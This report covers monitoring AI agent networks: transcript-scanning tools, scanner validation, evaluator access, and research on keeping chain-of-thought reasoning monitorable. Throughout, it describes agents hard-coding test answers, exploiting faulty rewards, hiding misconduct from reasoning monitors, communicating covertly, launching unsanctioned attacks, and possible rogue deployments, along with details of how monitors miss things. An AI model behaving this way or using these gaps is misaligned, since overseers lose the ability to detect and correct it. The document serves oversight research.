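If each agent's work stays the same, the amount of text, the computing power needed to read every transcript and the number of false alarms all grow in proportion to the number of agents. At an overhead of 20%, monitoring 1,200 agents takes as much computing power as running 240 more, and monitoring 12,000 takes as much as running 2,400 more. Monitors can work in parallel, so an operator with enough of them needn't wait longer for a first verdict on each run as the number of agents grows.

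The reading needed to connect transcripts can grow much faster than the number of transcripts. A monitor that compares every pair among n transcripts has to read each one n − 1 times. For 1,200 transcripts of a million tokens each, that is about 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with 1.2 billion for reading each transcript once. With ten times as many agents, comparing every pair would require about a hundred times as much reading.

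Following only the messages that agents send each other takes less work, but if the agents share a board, that work can still grow much faster than the number of agents. If each agent posts as often as before and reads everything the others post, ten times as many agents produce about a hundred times as many readings. In the Hugging Face incident, other agents could in principle have read the 70,000 messages and files a total of 84 million times. A log of which agent opened which item would let a monitor ignore possible readings that never happened.

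Delays in human review can also grow out of proportion. Suppose alerts arrive at random, and one responder takes 15 minutes on average to deal with each, some taking much longer than others. A standard queueing formula gives the average wait before the responder gets to an alert:

wait = 15 minutes × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the share of time the responder is busy. With two alerts an hour, ρ is 50% and the average wait is 15 minutes. With 3.6 alerts an hour, ρ is 90% and the average wait is 135 minutes. An 80% increase in agents makes the wait nine times as long, far beyond a 30-minute limit.

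A second responder would cut the average wait to about four minutes, so the operator has to add staff before the first responder is fully occupied. The operator can also group related alerts. If 53 agents post on the same unauthorised board, one responder can investigate the alerts as a single case, provided the monitoring system links them.

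## What tools and access do third-party evaluators have?

A company already has its own agents' transcripts. A third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or investigates its incidents, has to generate transcripts itself or ask for them. Like the company, it then has the problem of how much there is to read. According to AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the institute's tests produce thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long.

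Evaluators read transcripts partly to check their own results, because a pass rate doesn't show whether an agent passed by cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes building AI tools to find and fix such cases in its own tests.

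### From raw logs to a finding

Evaluators first have to obtain a record that contains the evidence they need. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and compares logging methods by what they capture. It warns that even a detailed log may not provide enough evidence. Its criteria list an agent's reasoning, its permissions and its messages to other agents separately, and a log can contain every tool call without any of the three. In the archive case, such a log would show the deletion but not the first agent's doubt or the handoff that left it out.

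Next, the evaluator puts the transcripts into a common format. Inspect Scout, an open-source analysis tool from AISI and the software group Meridian Labs, can import records from several logging services and from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. But Wang and colleagues caution that records with the same structure can differ in meaning. A field called "reasoning" might hold the raw chain of thought from one developer's model and a summary from another's, so comparing the two models' scores would partly measure the summariser.

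The third step is to search the transcripts and classify what they contain. In Scout, a scanner is a function that takes part of a transcript and returns a result, such as yes or no, a number or a category. The simplest kind searches for specific words. This takes little compute, but a search for "hard-code" would miss the billing agent, which wrote that it would "return the expected answers". The other kind asks a language model a question about the transcript. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* gives examples of scanners that detect refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and attempts to use tools that aren't available.

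Classifying agent behaviour requires agreed categories. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a set built from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in research papers. The set has 10 actions, such as planning, evaluating and executing, divided into 46 sub-actions and 120 narrower categories. An automated tool splits a transcript into turns, picks out the phrases that indicate behaviour, and labels them with the help of a library of ambiguous cases that people have already decided.

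The result is a profile of how an agent works. For two software agents, SWE-Agent and HyperAgent, executing made up 29.5% and 17.3% of the labelled behaviour respectively, though the two samples covered different programming problems. Such a profile can help explain why an agent fails, but it is a poor way to detect misconduct. The billing agent planned, executed and evaluated, but an agent that repaired the calendar library honestly would have done the same.

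People also have to read some transcripts. AISI recommends doing this before writing a scanner, because the evaluator needs to know what the transcripts look like to decide which signals to search for. The evaluator should also read some after the scan, including ones the scanner didn't flag, because what the scanner missed can only be found there.

### Checking a scanner against 200 labelled transcripts

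A scanner's results mean little until someone has compared them with human judgement. For example, an evaluator who wants to know how often agents report unfinished work as finished might have two reviewers independently label the same 200 transcripts.

| | Reviewer B: false report | Reviewer B: no false report |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: false report | 30 | 10 |
| Reviewer A: no false report | 6 | 154 |

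They agree on 184 of the 200, or 92%. That sounds excellent, but most transcripts are harmless, so two reviewers who guessed would also agree often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Reviewer A says yes to 20% of the transcripts and reviewer B to 18%, so by chance both would say yes to 3.6% and both would say no to 65.6%. That makes pₑ 69.2% and κ about 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

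For comparison, two of the researchers who built the behaviour categories reached a κ of 0.87 on the 10 main actions and 0.72 on the sub-actions. Agreement between a language model and one of these researchers was 0.74 on the main actions and 0.71 on the sub-actions. The two researchers labelled only 20 sentences from research papers, so those figures are at best a rough guide to agreement on messy transcripts.

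The reviewers discuss the 16 transcripts they disagreed on and decide that 10 are false reports. The evaluator now has 40 bad transcripts and 160 harmless ones. The scanner flags 34 of the bad ones and 8 of the harmless ones, so its recall is 85% and its false positive rate is 5%. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a public collection of labelled agent runs, reports that the best monitors caught about 80–90% of the bad runs at a 5% false positive rate.

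Scout keeps a running percentage of verdicts that match the human labels, as Meridian Labs' *Validation* explains. Here that would be 93%. A scanner that never flagged anything would get 80%, so the evaluator should report recall and the false positive rate separately. The evaluator should also report results for easy and disputed cases separately. If the scanner caught 28 of the 30 transcripts that both reviewers flagged but only 6 of the 10 they disagreed on, leaving out the disputed transcripts would raise its recall from 85% to 93%.

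The evaluator can use the labelled transcripts to improve the scanner's instructions or to test the scanner's accuracy, but shouldn't use the same ones for both. Scout's developers intend the labels mainly as quick feedback while somebody rewrites the instructions. After twenty rewrites, the instructions may suit those 200 transcripts better than any others, and the evaluator would need newly labelled transcripts to find out.

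Sampling error remains, and it is larger than many readers would expect. With 34 successes out of 40, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 71% to 93%. With 8 false positives out of 160, the interval for the false positive rate is about 2.6% to 9.6%.

The evaluator then scans 10,000 new transcripts, and the scanner flags 900. After correcting for the two error rates, the evaluator estimates that 5% of the transcripts contain a false report. But if the false positive rate were actually 2.6%, the estimate would be nearly 8%. If it were 9.6%, false alarms alone could account for every flag, so the evaluator can't yet rule out that false reports are very rare.

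Labeling more harmless transcripts would make the estimate more precise. If 5% of 1,600 such transcripts were still wrongly flagged, the false positive rate would lie between about 4.0% and 6.2%, and the estimate between about 3.6% and 6.2%. Labeling that many takes a lot of tedious reading.

### Which tools can read several agents together?

Four tools cover most of this work, and they differ most in how they treat linked agents.

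| Tool | Publisher | Main job | Treatment of linked agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | AISI and Meridian Labs | Runs tests and displays the logs | Leaves the analysis to a person or to Scout |
| Inspect Scout | AISI and Meridian Labs | Runs scanners over transcripts | Can scan each agent separately and list the results together |
| Docent | Transluce | Searches, grades and groups runs | Can put several agents' transcripts in front of one model |
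| Hawk | METR | Runs Inspect and Scout on a large scale | Depends on Scout |

AISI's *Inspect* is a framework for building and running evaluations. It includes over 200 ready-made evaluations and a log viewer. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* analyzes transcripts. It can handle thousands and processes 25 in parallel by default.

A coding agent may create several sub-agents in one session. Scout can arrange such a session as a tree, with the main agent at the root and the sub-agents as branches. With this option on, it normally scans every branch, but one at a time. Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent* states that Scout gives each agent its own result and doesn't merge them. In the archive case, if the three agents were branches of one session, a scanner that checked whether an agent had ignored a warning could correctly return "no" for all three. An evaluator can write a custom scanner that reads the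 branches together, but has to know that one is needed.

Some of Scout's other defaults affect what an evaluator finds. When an agent's transcript is too long for the scanning model, Scout splits it and combines the answers. For a yes-or-no question, a "yes" for any piece counts as a "yes" for the whole transcript, which increases false alarms. Scout averages numerical scores, so if one piece out of ten gets a suspicion score of 90 and the others get 10, the transcript scores 18 and a person may never review it. Setting Scout to use the maximum instead fixes this. Scout also skips small helper agents that answer a single request, such as one that checks whether a command is safe, although an evaluator investigating a failed safeguard might want to see that exchange.

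Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, is better suited to linked agents. Transluce's *Agent Run* explains that a run, Docent's basic unit, can contain several agents' transcripts and that Docent's search reads the whole run. If the evaluator loaded the three archive agents' transcripts as one run, a model could examine the doubt, the shortened report and the deletion together.

The evaluator has to decide in advance which transcripts belong together. Docent grades one run at a time, and a query can't go beyond a single collection of runs, according to Transluce's *Data Models Overview*. If agents were meant to work alone but found a way to communicate, as in the Hugging Face incident, their transcripts would probably arrive as separate runs, and someone would have to discover the connection before grouping them.

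For larger questions, Docent alternates between querying a database and having a model read the results. For example, one query might select 100 transcripts, and a model would summarise the mistakes in each. A second query would then gather the summaries, and a model would sort them into groups. Each row of a query's result becomes one request to the model, so the query determines which material the model reads together. The evaluator can inspect every step and rerun the analysis, so the analysis is easier to check than a free-form report from an AI analyst.

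This design still can't fit hundreds of million-token transcripts into one request. For long material, Transluce recommends random sampling, or summarising each transcript and grouping the summaries. Both are reasonable for finding common failures, but a random sample will probably miss a rare one, and the handoff experiments showed that summaries easily lose the condition that mattered. Transluce also warns that a model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to report a difference even when there isn't a valid one. It suggests measuring each transcript separately and comparing the numbers.

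METR's Hawk, which is open source, mainly runs these tools on many machines. At least one government unit uses it. METR's *Running Scout Scans* lists METR's own scanners for reward hacking, sandbagging and broken test environments, and gives a limit of five million transcripts per scan.

Unlike most users of Scout, METR holds transcripts from unreleased models, and sending one company's transcripts to another company's model could disclose secrets to a competitor. Hawk therefore checks which scanning models may read each evaluation. The user can list up to nine models, and Hawk sends each evaluation to the first one allowed to read it. If none of them may read a particular evaluation, Hawk won't start until the user adds a suitable model or explicitly excludes that evaluation.

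The rule protects confidentiality, but it may limit an evaluator to the developer's own model or an open-weight model that the evaluator hosts. The developer's model could share the agent's blind spots, and the open-weight model may be weaker.

AISI has since added Transect, an open-source tool for following long agent runs. It helps users decide what to investigate closely and check their interpretation against the transcript.

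### Writing one record and checking many rules

Evaluators often have to go back to transcripts they have already scanned, because an incident raises a question nobody had asked. Rereading everything for each new question is expensive. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, tested a way to avoid it:

1. A model reads each transcript once and writes a ledger, a factual record of what the agent did, to whom, with which files and amounts. It doesn't know what rules anyone will check later, and its instructions forbid it to judge the agent.
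2. When somebody writes a new rule, a second model checks it against the ledger without seeing the transcript.

The method costs less than rereading once the number of rules, k, is large enough:

k > cost of writing the ledger / (cost of rereading the transcript − cost of checking the ledger)

On one benchmark, checking a rule took about 30,000 tokens by rereading and about 2,100 with a ledger. Writing the ledger took roughly 32,000 tokens, so the ledger method used fewer tokens overall from the second rule on. For eight rules, it took 45,000–50,000 tokens, including writing the ledger, compared with 240,000 for rereading.

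Accuracy mostly held up with ledgers, and sometimes improved. The researchers measured how often a monitor would give a rule-breaking run a higher suspicion score than a compliant one, where guessing would score 0.5. On rules that required combining several facts, such as forbidding emails to anyone the user hadn't mentioned, a 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.777 with ledgers and 0.706 with full transcripts. A 31-billion-parameter model reading the full transcripts scored 0.713. But the larger model did better on another benchmark, where the rules involved counting orders and adding up payments.

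The failures matter more for agent networks. Ledgers missed evidence in long tool outputs and in the content of messages, and failed when they didn't record which agent had taken an action. The researchers also removed the agents' hidden reasoning from the main benchmark's transcripts, so the results don't show whether a ledger can preserve a chain of thought. In the archive case, a later rule against relying on outdated retention lists would work only if the ledger's writer had happened to record the date. Evaluators should keep the original transcripts and use ledgers as an index to them.

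### Raw reasoning, summaries or nothing

Tools can't recover text that the developer withholds. With raw chains of thought, an evaluator can run CoT-only, action-only and full-context monitors on the same transcripts and measure how much the reasoning improves detection. With summaries, the evaluator can't tell whether a missing clue was never in the reasoning or was left out of the summary, a problem METR had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with no access to the reasoning can test only monitors that read actions.

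Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can run them and record what they write. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models done without any company's involvement. But evaluators still need access to a developer to learn how it uses its agents internally and whether anybody monitors them.

METR had the broadest access of this kind for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 and based on an assessment in February and March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models with access to the models' chains of thought, and gave it non-public information about how they used agents internally.

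The central question was whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. They couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

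METR found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so it considered monitoring that reasoning likely to work. Its evidence came from four benchmarks that models had to answer without reasoning, experiments with misleading reasoning, and confidential details of the models' architecture. The architectural details let it conclude that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of sequential reasoning without writing, which no outsider could have established from transcripts alone.

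The companies stated that they hadn't intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. This was weaker evidence because it doesn't cover accidents, and OpenAI has acknowledged accidentally grading the reasoning of several models. An evaluator would need training records to check for that.

A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving agent to test the company's monitors. The researcher got past the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An agent has to do much of that thinking in its chain of thought, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to evade the monitors.

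That argument gets weaker as agents need to write out less of their reasoning. METR made its assessment about six months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can solve much harder problems without written reasoning. METR carried out a second risk assessment from August to October 2026. METR favours regular assessments of a whole company over one assessment of each model at release. Astra is a good reason for that approach, because the properties that make monitoring work can change from one model to the next.

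AISI has similar access. Its control team tests frontier AI companies' internal monitors by trying to defeat them, which can reveal weaknesses that testing the model alone would miss.

### Time and the right to publish

Third-party evaluators often get too little time to use their access. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* reports that OpenAI and the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had planned for two days on site, but the investigators needed six. AISI had not finished its agentic tests of Astra's monitorability when OpenAI released the model in September, so a buyer deciding then whether to give Astra access to its systems lacked the most relevant results.

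An evaluator may also learn things it can't make public. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used publicly, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. Readers can't judge how much the unpublished evidence would have changed their view.

*Total research transparency would be nice*, written by someone who had just run a months-long assessment of loss-of-control risk at AI companies, complains that evaluators must justify in advance each piece of information they want to publish. The burden should be on the company. Evaluators can't always explain beforehand why a detail matters, since other researchers may be the ones who discover its significance. Companies have legitimate secrets, such as the design of an unreleased model, but they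 could be required to explain each redaction.

Confidentiality also limits how much an evaluator's own staff can check each other's work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This makes leaks less likely, but fewer colleagues can look for mistakes in the analysis.

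METR accepts no payment for its assessments, which removes one conflict of interest, but it still uses access and free computing credits from the companies it assesses. A company that disliked a report could refuse METR's next request, even if METR had good tools and charged no fee.

### When the evaluator's own agents misbehave

Evaluators also run powerful agents, sometimes with fewer safeguards than a customer would have, so their own tests need monitoring. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later traced an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

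Most of the tools described above work on finished transcripts. They can help an evaluator explain an incident like this and find similar ones, but they can't stop an agent that is still running. On 1 October, AISI described security changes it had recently made to its own evaluations, including real-time monitoring, and acknowledged that it had more work to do.

Live monitoring is harder than scanning a finished log, because the monitor has to judge an agent before its plan is complete. It also has to distinguish attacks that are part of the test from attacks that aren't. In a cyber evaluation, both may use the same commands on different targets, so the monitor needs an accurate list of the systems the agent is allowed to access. False alarms can delay the evaluation, and if they stop legitimate runs early, they can also make a model look less capable than it is. An evaluator that halts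 runs automatically therefore has to record each halt and exclude or repeat the affected runs.

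## Can monitorability be preserved, or replaced by something else?

Better tools and wider access help evaluators only while agents write something informative. As models become more capable, they will probably need to write less, and developers can't easily prevent that. But developers can choose what to reward in training and add other ways to catch misconduct.

### Why developers try not to grade the reasoning

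Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever came before a high reward, including the reasoning. Suppose a developer gives the billing agent one point for passing the tests, but withholds it whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in the agent's chain of thought. An honest repair that works 30% of the time earns 0.3 points on average. The shortcut earns nothing if the agent writes down its plan, and a full point if it doesn't. Training can therefore teach the agent to stop writing down the plan but keep taking the shortcut. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that training against a chain-of-thought monitor can teach a model to keep misbehaving while revealing less of it in its reasoning.

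Rewarding a model for reasoning that sounds considerate carries a similar risk, because the model can write such text without acting on it. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice".

### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026, both companies disclosed that they had graded reasoning by mistake. A technical error at Anthropic exposed the chain of thought to the reward signal in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed the reasoning of an earlier model, Opus 4, apparently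 because it had not clearly decided whether to avoid doing so.

Redwood estimates that a few hours of work would have revealed the largest error. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 has a 99.98% chance of containing at least one. The same sample would have about a 1% chance of containing an episode with the smaller error, so Redwood also suggests an automated test that changes only the reasoning in a recorded episode and checks whether the reward changes.

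Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, but doesn't think these errors are the main cause. He suspects Claude models don't clearly separate their thinking from their output, so training on the output also shapes the thinking. Redwood adds that Anthropic relied little on chain-of-thought monitoring in its risk report, so the errors undermined few of the company's safety claims.

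In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI later built a system to detect such grading, scanned its past training runs, and found it had made the same mistake. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, a grader that could see the reasoning had scored 1.5% of the episodes in question.

OpenAI looked for damage in several ways. It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't, and they agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see it but had slightly different instructions. Monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it didn't rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking. In other experiments, it graded reasoning deliberately and saw no substantial change in the properties it measured. Nearly all of these experiments had more affected samples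 than any released model.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concludes that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure had caused. The remaining concern is about rare effects. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marked it down each time, that would be only 15 episodes in every million, and the monitorability score might not change. But Redwood guesses that the whole training run may have covered ten trillion tokens, in which case those episodes would contain about 150 million tokens. That might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning such a wish.

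Redwood puts the probability of something like this at perhaps 3%. Even then, the model would probably reveal a harmful plan while carrying it out, so people would mainly lose an early sign that its goals were wrong. The reviewer had to take some of OpenAI's claims on trust and wrote that the evidence wouldn't convince anyone who suspected selective reporting.

### Faulty rewards can have the same effect

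A model's reasoning can become misleading even if the developer doesn't train the reasoning directly. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters on rewards that contradicted the task. In one task, they told the model to stay under a word limit but rewarded it for exceeding the limit. In another, they asked it to compare two equally good answers and rewarded it for preferring the one from Google's Gemini. In a coding task, they rewarded programs that passed some but not all of the tests.

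The models learned to do what earned the reward. For example, they broke the word limit every time, sometimes writing three times as much as it allowed, even though their reasoning mostly discussed how to stay within it. Across the three tasks, a monitor that read only the chain of thought flagged 18% of the cases in which a model had exploited the reward. A stronger monitor helped only when the reasoning contained a clue.

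Monitorability can fall even when the reward doesn't openly contradict the instructions, and real rewards seldom do. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, monitorability fell further for two of the three models. This is a serious problem because developers can't check every training task perfectly.

The researchers also tested a remedy. A second model compared high- and low-scoring attempts and described what the reward seemed to favour. The researchers then trained the original model again with this description in half of its prompts, so that it would learn to mention the reward in its reasoning. The monitor's recall rose from 18% to 85%, but it also flagged more of the models that had trained on correct rewards.

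The models still exploited the faulty rewards in 79% of cases, down from 87%. The description may therefore be more useful than the second round of training. A developer who reads that a reward favours programs that fail a test can fix the reward.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, released in October 2026, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues take a different approach. They reward a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's own output, whatever that output is. Their measure is conditional mutual information:

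I(A; C | P) = H(A | P) − H(A | P, C)

As before, P is the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer or other output. H measures uncertainty, so the formula gives how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. Suppose a model repairs a program in half of its attempts and hard-codes the answers in the other half. An observer who knows only the prompt has one bit of uncertainty about which it will do. The mutual information is one bit if the reasoning always reveals the choice, and zero if the reasoning is the same phrase every time.

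During training, the model makes several attempts at each prompt. The method then checks how probable each output is after its own chain of thought, compared with its average probability after all the chains of thought for that prompt:

reward = log(probability after its own reasoning / average probability) / length of the output

Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the reasoning from three other attempts. The average of all four is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. If all four attempts contained identical reasoning, the output's probability after its own reasoning would equal the average, and the reward would be zero.

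The model being trained supplies all these probabilities, so the method needs no monitor and no labelled examples of misconduct. The model therefore has no particular monitor to learn to evade, and it isn't penalised for stating a bad plan. The method does put direct pressure on the chain of thought, but to reveal more about the output rather than to look good.

A model could also raise its score by inventing a private code in which harmless phrases stand for particular outputs. The method discourages this by penalising the model if the same chain of thought starts to lead to different outputs. It also gives no extra reward for improving the most informative quarter of the attempts, so training concentrates on the others.

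Anwar and colleagues first tested the method on models whose reasoning other training had already made less useful to a monitor. Two of these models had learned to conceal misconduct:

| Model | Misconduct | How often it occurred, before and after | Monitor's recall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code that passed only the tests it had seen | 86.3%, 26.6% | 1.4%, 37.4% |
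| GPT-OSS-120B | Denying product defects to customers | 55.6%, 24.5% | 39.5%, 93.1% |

In the coding experiment, the false positive rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding only longer reasoning gave a recall of 3.9%, so extra length explains little of the improvement. Without the penalty on private codes, recall reached 54.5%, but the false positive rate was 20.1% and the model solved far fewer problems honestly. Before the training, this model often described a general solution in its reasoning and then hard-coded the answers. Afterwards, its reasoning more often matched the program it wrote, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining misconduct.

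On another version of GPT-OSS-120B, which had learned to reason more briefly, the method recovered 56% of the monitorability lost on graduate-level science questions and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition maths it recovered only 24%.

The method also helped a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded. On three safety benchmarks, a monitor that read part of the reasoning became 5 to 11 percentage points better at predicting whether the response would be unsafe.

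However, the objective rewards a model for revealing what it will do, even if it doesn't reveal why. A chain of thought that ends "so the answer is D" predicts the answer very well, even if it never mentions the professor whose opinion produced it. The researchers found that removing copied answers from the reasoning hardly changed their results, so such copying doesn't explain the gains. But a model that deliberately underperforms could still earn the reward by writing a coherent argument for its wrong answer.

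### Teaching a model to name its influences

In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) address that missing reason. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed by one addition, such as a medical finding, a suggested answer, or an incentive to deceive or underperform. They trained three models, with 4, 9 and 24 billion parameters, to explain in their reasoning how the addition affected them.

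They compared three training methods. In the first, a copy of the model received extra guidance and wrote clear explanations, and the trained model learned to imitate them without the guidance. In the second, the model wrote its own reasoning and the guided copy scored it token by token. The third used reinforcement learning. The model earned 4 points if it did what the added text encouraged and its reasoning gave that text as the cause, lost 2 points if only one of those was true, and received 0 points if neither was.

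The third method therefore rewards a model more for deceiving openly than for not deceiving at all. A developer would have to make sure the model became more candid without becoming less honest. This method also uses a language model to judge the reasoning during training, which Anwar and colleagues avoid. Fu and colleagues tested the results with other monitors, but not on models instructed to hide their reasoning.

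Fu and colleagues also improve on OpenAI's scoring of intervention tests, which can overstate recall, by calculating the lowest and highest possible recall. If a hint raises the number of runs that give a certain answer from 30 to 60 out of 100, and the monitor flags 30 of those 60, its true recall could be from 0% to 100%. If it flags 45, its true recall is at least 50%.

The combined monitoring score rose in all 27 combinations of model, training method and monitor with the higher figure, and in 26 with the lower one. The gains ranged from almost nothing to about 30 points out of 100. Reinforcement learning on the 24-billion-parameter model produced the largest gain, from 46 to 76 with one monitor. The score fell considerably on some individual tasks.

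### Would this work on frontier models and agent networks?

Neither study answers this question. Their largest models had 24 and 120 billion parameters, and most of the tasks called for a single answer or program. Anwar and colleagues say that comparing alternative continuations takes increasing amounts of computation for agents that work over many steps. They also don't know how long the gains last under further training, or how well they persist when a model tries to evade monitoring.

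Both methods make a model more inclined to reveal what it is doing, but neither makes the model need to write out its reasoning. A model like GPT-6 Astra can do more without writing, so monitoring would depend more heavily on its learned habit of revealing what it is doing. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the same weakness, since it generally writes out its reasoning but can withhold information when told to, according to Google DeepMind's safety report, cited in *Monitorability Is Trainable*.

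Agent networks can also lose context. In the archive case, even if the second agent's reasoning had perfectly predicted its one-page summary, the summary would still have left out the doubt about the retention list. A developer might instead reward an agent for preserving the restrictions and doubts it received, but neither study tested this.

Training for monitorability is promising enough to test on larger models, but developers shouldn't rely on it yet. The most useful next experiment would be to apply it to a frontier model, continue ordinary training, and then measure how well monitoring works on long tasks, using independent evidence of what the agents did.

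### Monitoring actions and internal activity

OpenAI names actions and activations, the numbers inside a model as it runs, as other sources of evidence for monitoring.

Actions are harder to hide than reasoning, because an agent can't delete a database without issuing a command to do it. An action monitor can catch forbidden internet access, stolen credentials or an edit to a test file, however little reasoning the agent writes down. It is much weaker when the action looks ordinary, as with deliberate underperformance, and it can't detect a plan before the agent starts to carry it out.

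Operators can reduce this weakness by restricting what agents can do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolated test environments and safeguards that block actions, alongside monitoring and efforts to make the models behave better. Blocking a connection protects an outside company even if nobody understands why the agent tried to open it. But an agent needs some permissions to be useful, and the agent that deleted archive 31 was using permissions it was supposed to have.

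Activation monitoring can reveal information that appears in neither the text nor the actions. The simplest tool is a linear probe:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of numbers inside the model at one point in its work, and w and b are values learned from labelled examples. The probe raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. In the safety tests by Anwar and colleagues, a probe predicted unsafe responses better than a text monitor on all three benchmarks, before and after the training. On one benchmark, balanced accuracy before training was 71% for the probe and 64% for the text monitor, where guessing would give 50%. The text monitor was a fairly small model, so a frontier model might have done better.

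A probe needs examples of what it should detect, so it may miss a new kind of misconduct. Responders also can't learn what an agent intends from a probe's score, whereas a written plan can include the target and the next step. Internal numbers may have different meanings in a new model than in the old one, so developers have to test their probes again and perhaps retrain them. Evaluators without access to the model's internals can't use probes. Training a model to avoid a probe's alerts could teach it to hide the warning signs, as training against a text monitor can.

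Researchers are also trying to read internal activity more broadly. *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) describes one such technique, the J-lens, which Anthropic developed from its study of patterns inside Claude models. As with any translation of internal numbers, researchers would have to test whether it includes the information that determines the model's behaviour. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum judged that such methods could one day match or exceed chain-of-thought monitoring but hadn't yet done so.

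*Astra is hard to monitor* said that OpenAI had no promising backup plan. That claim is now too pessimistic, because the monitoring system OpenAI described in October starts with activation probes. But the probes supplement reading the model's reasoning and don't yet replace it.

In a network, probes face the same problem as text monitors that read one agent at a time. The second archive agent wasn't trying to deceive anyone when it shortened the report, so its internal activity might have contained no warning sign.

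### Requiring agents to write to each other in plain language

An operator can also set rules for how its agents communicate. It could allow messages only through channels it records, require ordinary language, and have each handoff link to the records it summarises. In the archive case, a monitor could then have followed the link from the one-page summary to the first agent's report and found the words "confirm before use", which were missing from the summary.

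Recorded messages can show who assigned a task, who asked for help and which restrictions were lost as the task passed between agents. They reveal little about an agent that works alone, and a clear message can still be false or leave out the important part.

To enforce the rule, the operator would also have to block or record every shared place where agents can write, such as the software store in the Hugging Face incident. To check for shorthand, it could ask a model that hasn't seen the agents' earlier conversation to explain a sample of their messages. Agents that share context will naturally abbreviate some things, so a failed test would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove misconduct.

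A strict rule would also prevent agents from gaining speed by exchanging internal numbers instead of text. An operator might apply the rule only to agents that can delete data, spend money or change access permissions. But a harmless-looking research agent could pass bad information to one of them, so the rule would also have to cover the agents that supply their information.

### Industry norms

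The Frontier Model Forum recommends four norms. Developers should publish monitorability tests and report their results where appropriate; avoid training reasoning to look nice; prefer designs that require models to write out long chains of thought, at least until other methods provide similar insight; and use monitorability scores when choosing algorithms, data and designs. None of these norms covers messages between agents.

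OpenAI has made some progress on the first norm by publishing most of its tests and reporting results for new models. The last norm is harder to apply because it sets no minimum score. OpenAI measured Astra's decline and released the model anyway. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report monitorability. Knowing about the problem and reporting it were evidently not enough to prevent the decline.

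The main objection to stronger norms is that they can make models slower, more expensive or less capable. The Forum gives the example of rejecting a change that would slightly improve a model but make its reasoning much harder to read. Larger improvements are harder to reject, especially if a competitor may adopt them. Two of the Forum's norms apply only "all else equal", so a developer under commercial pressure can easily justify not following them.

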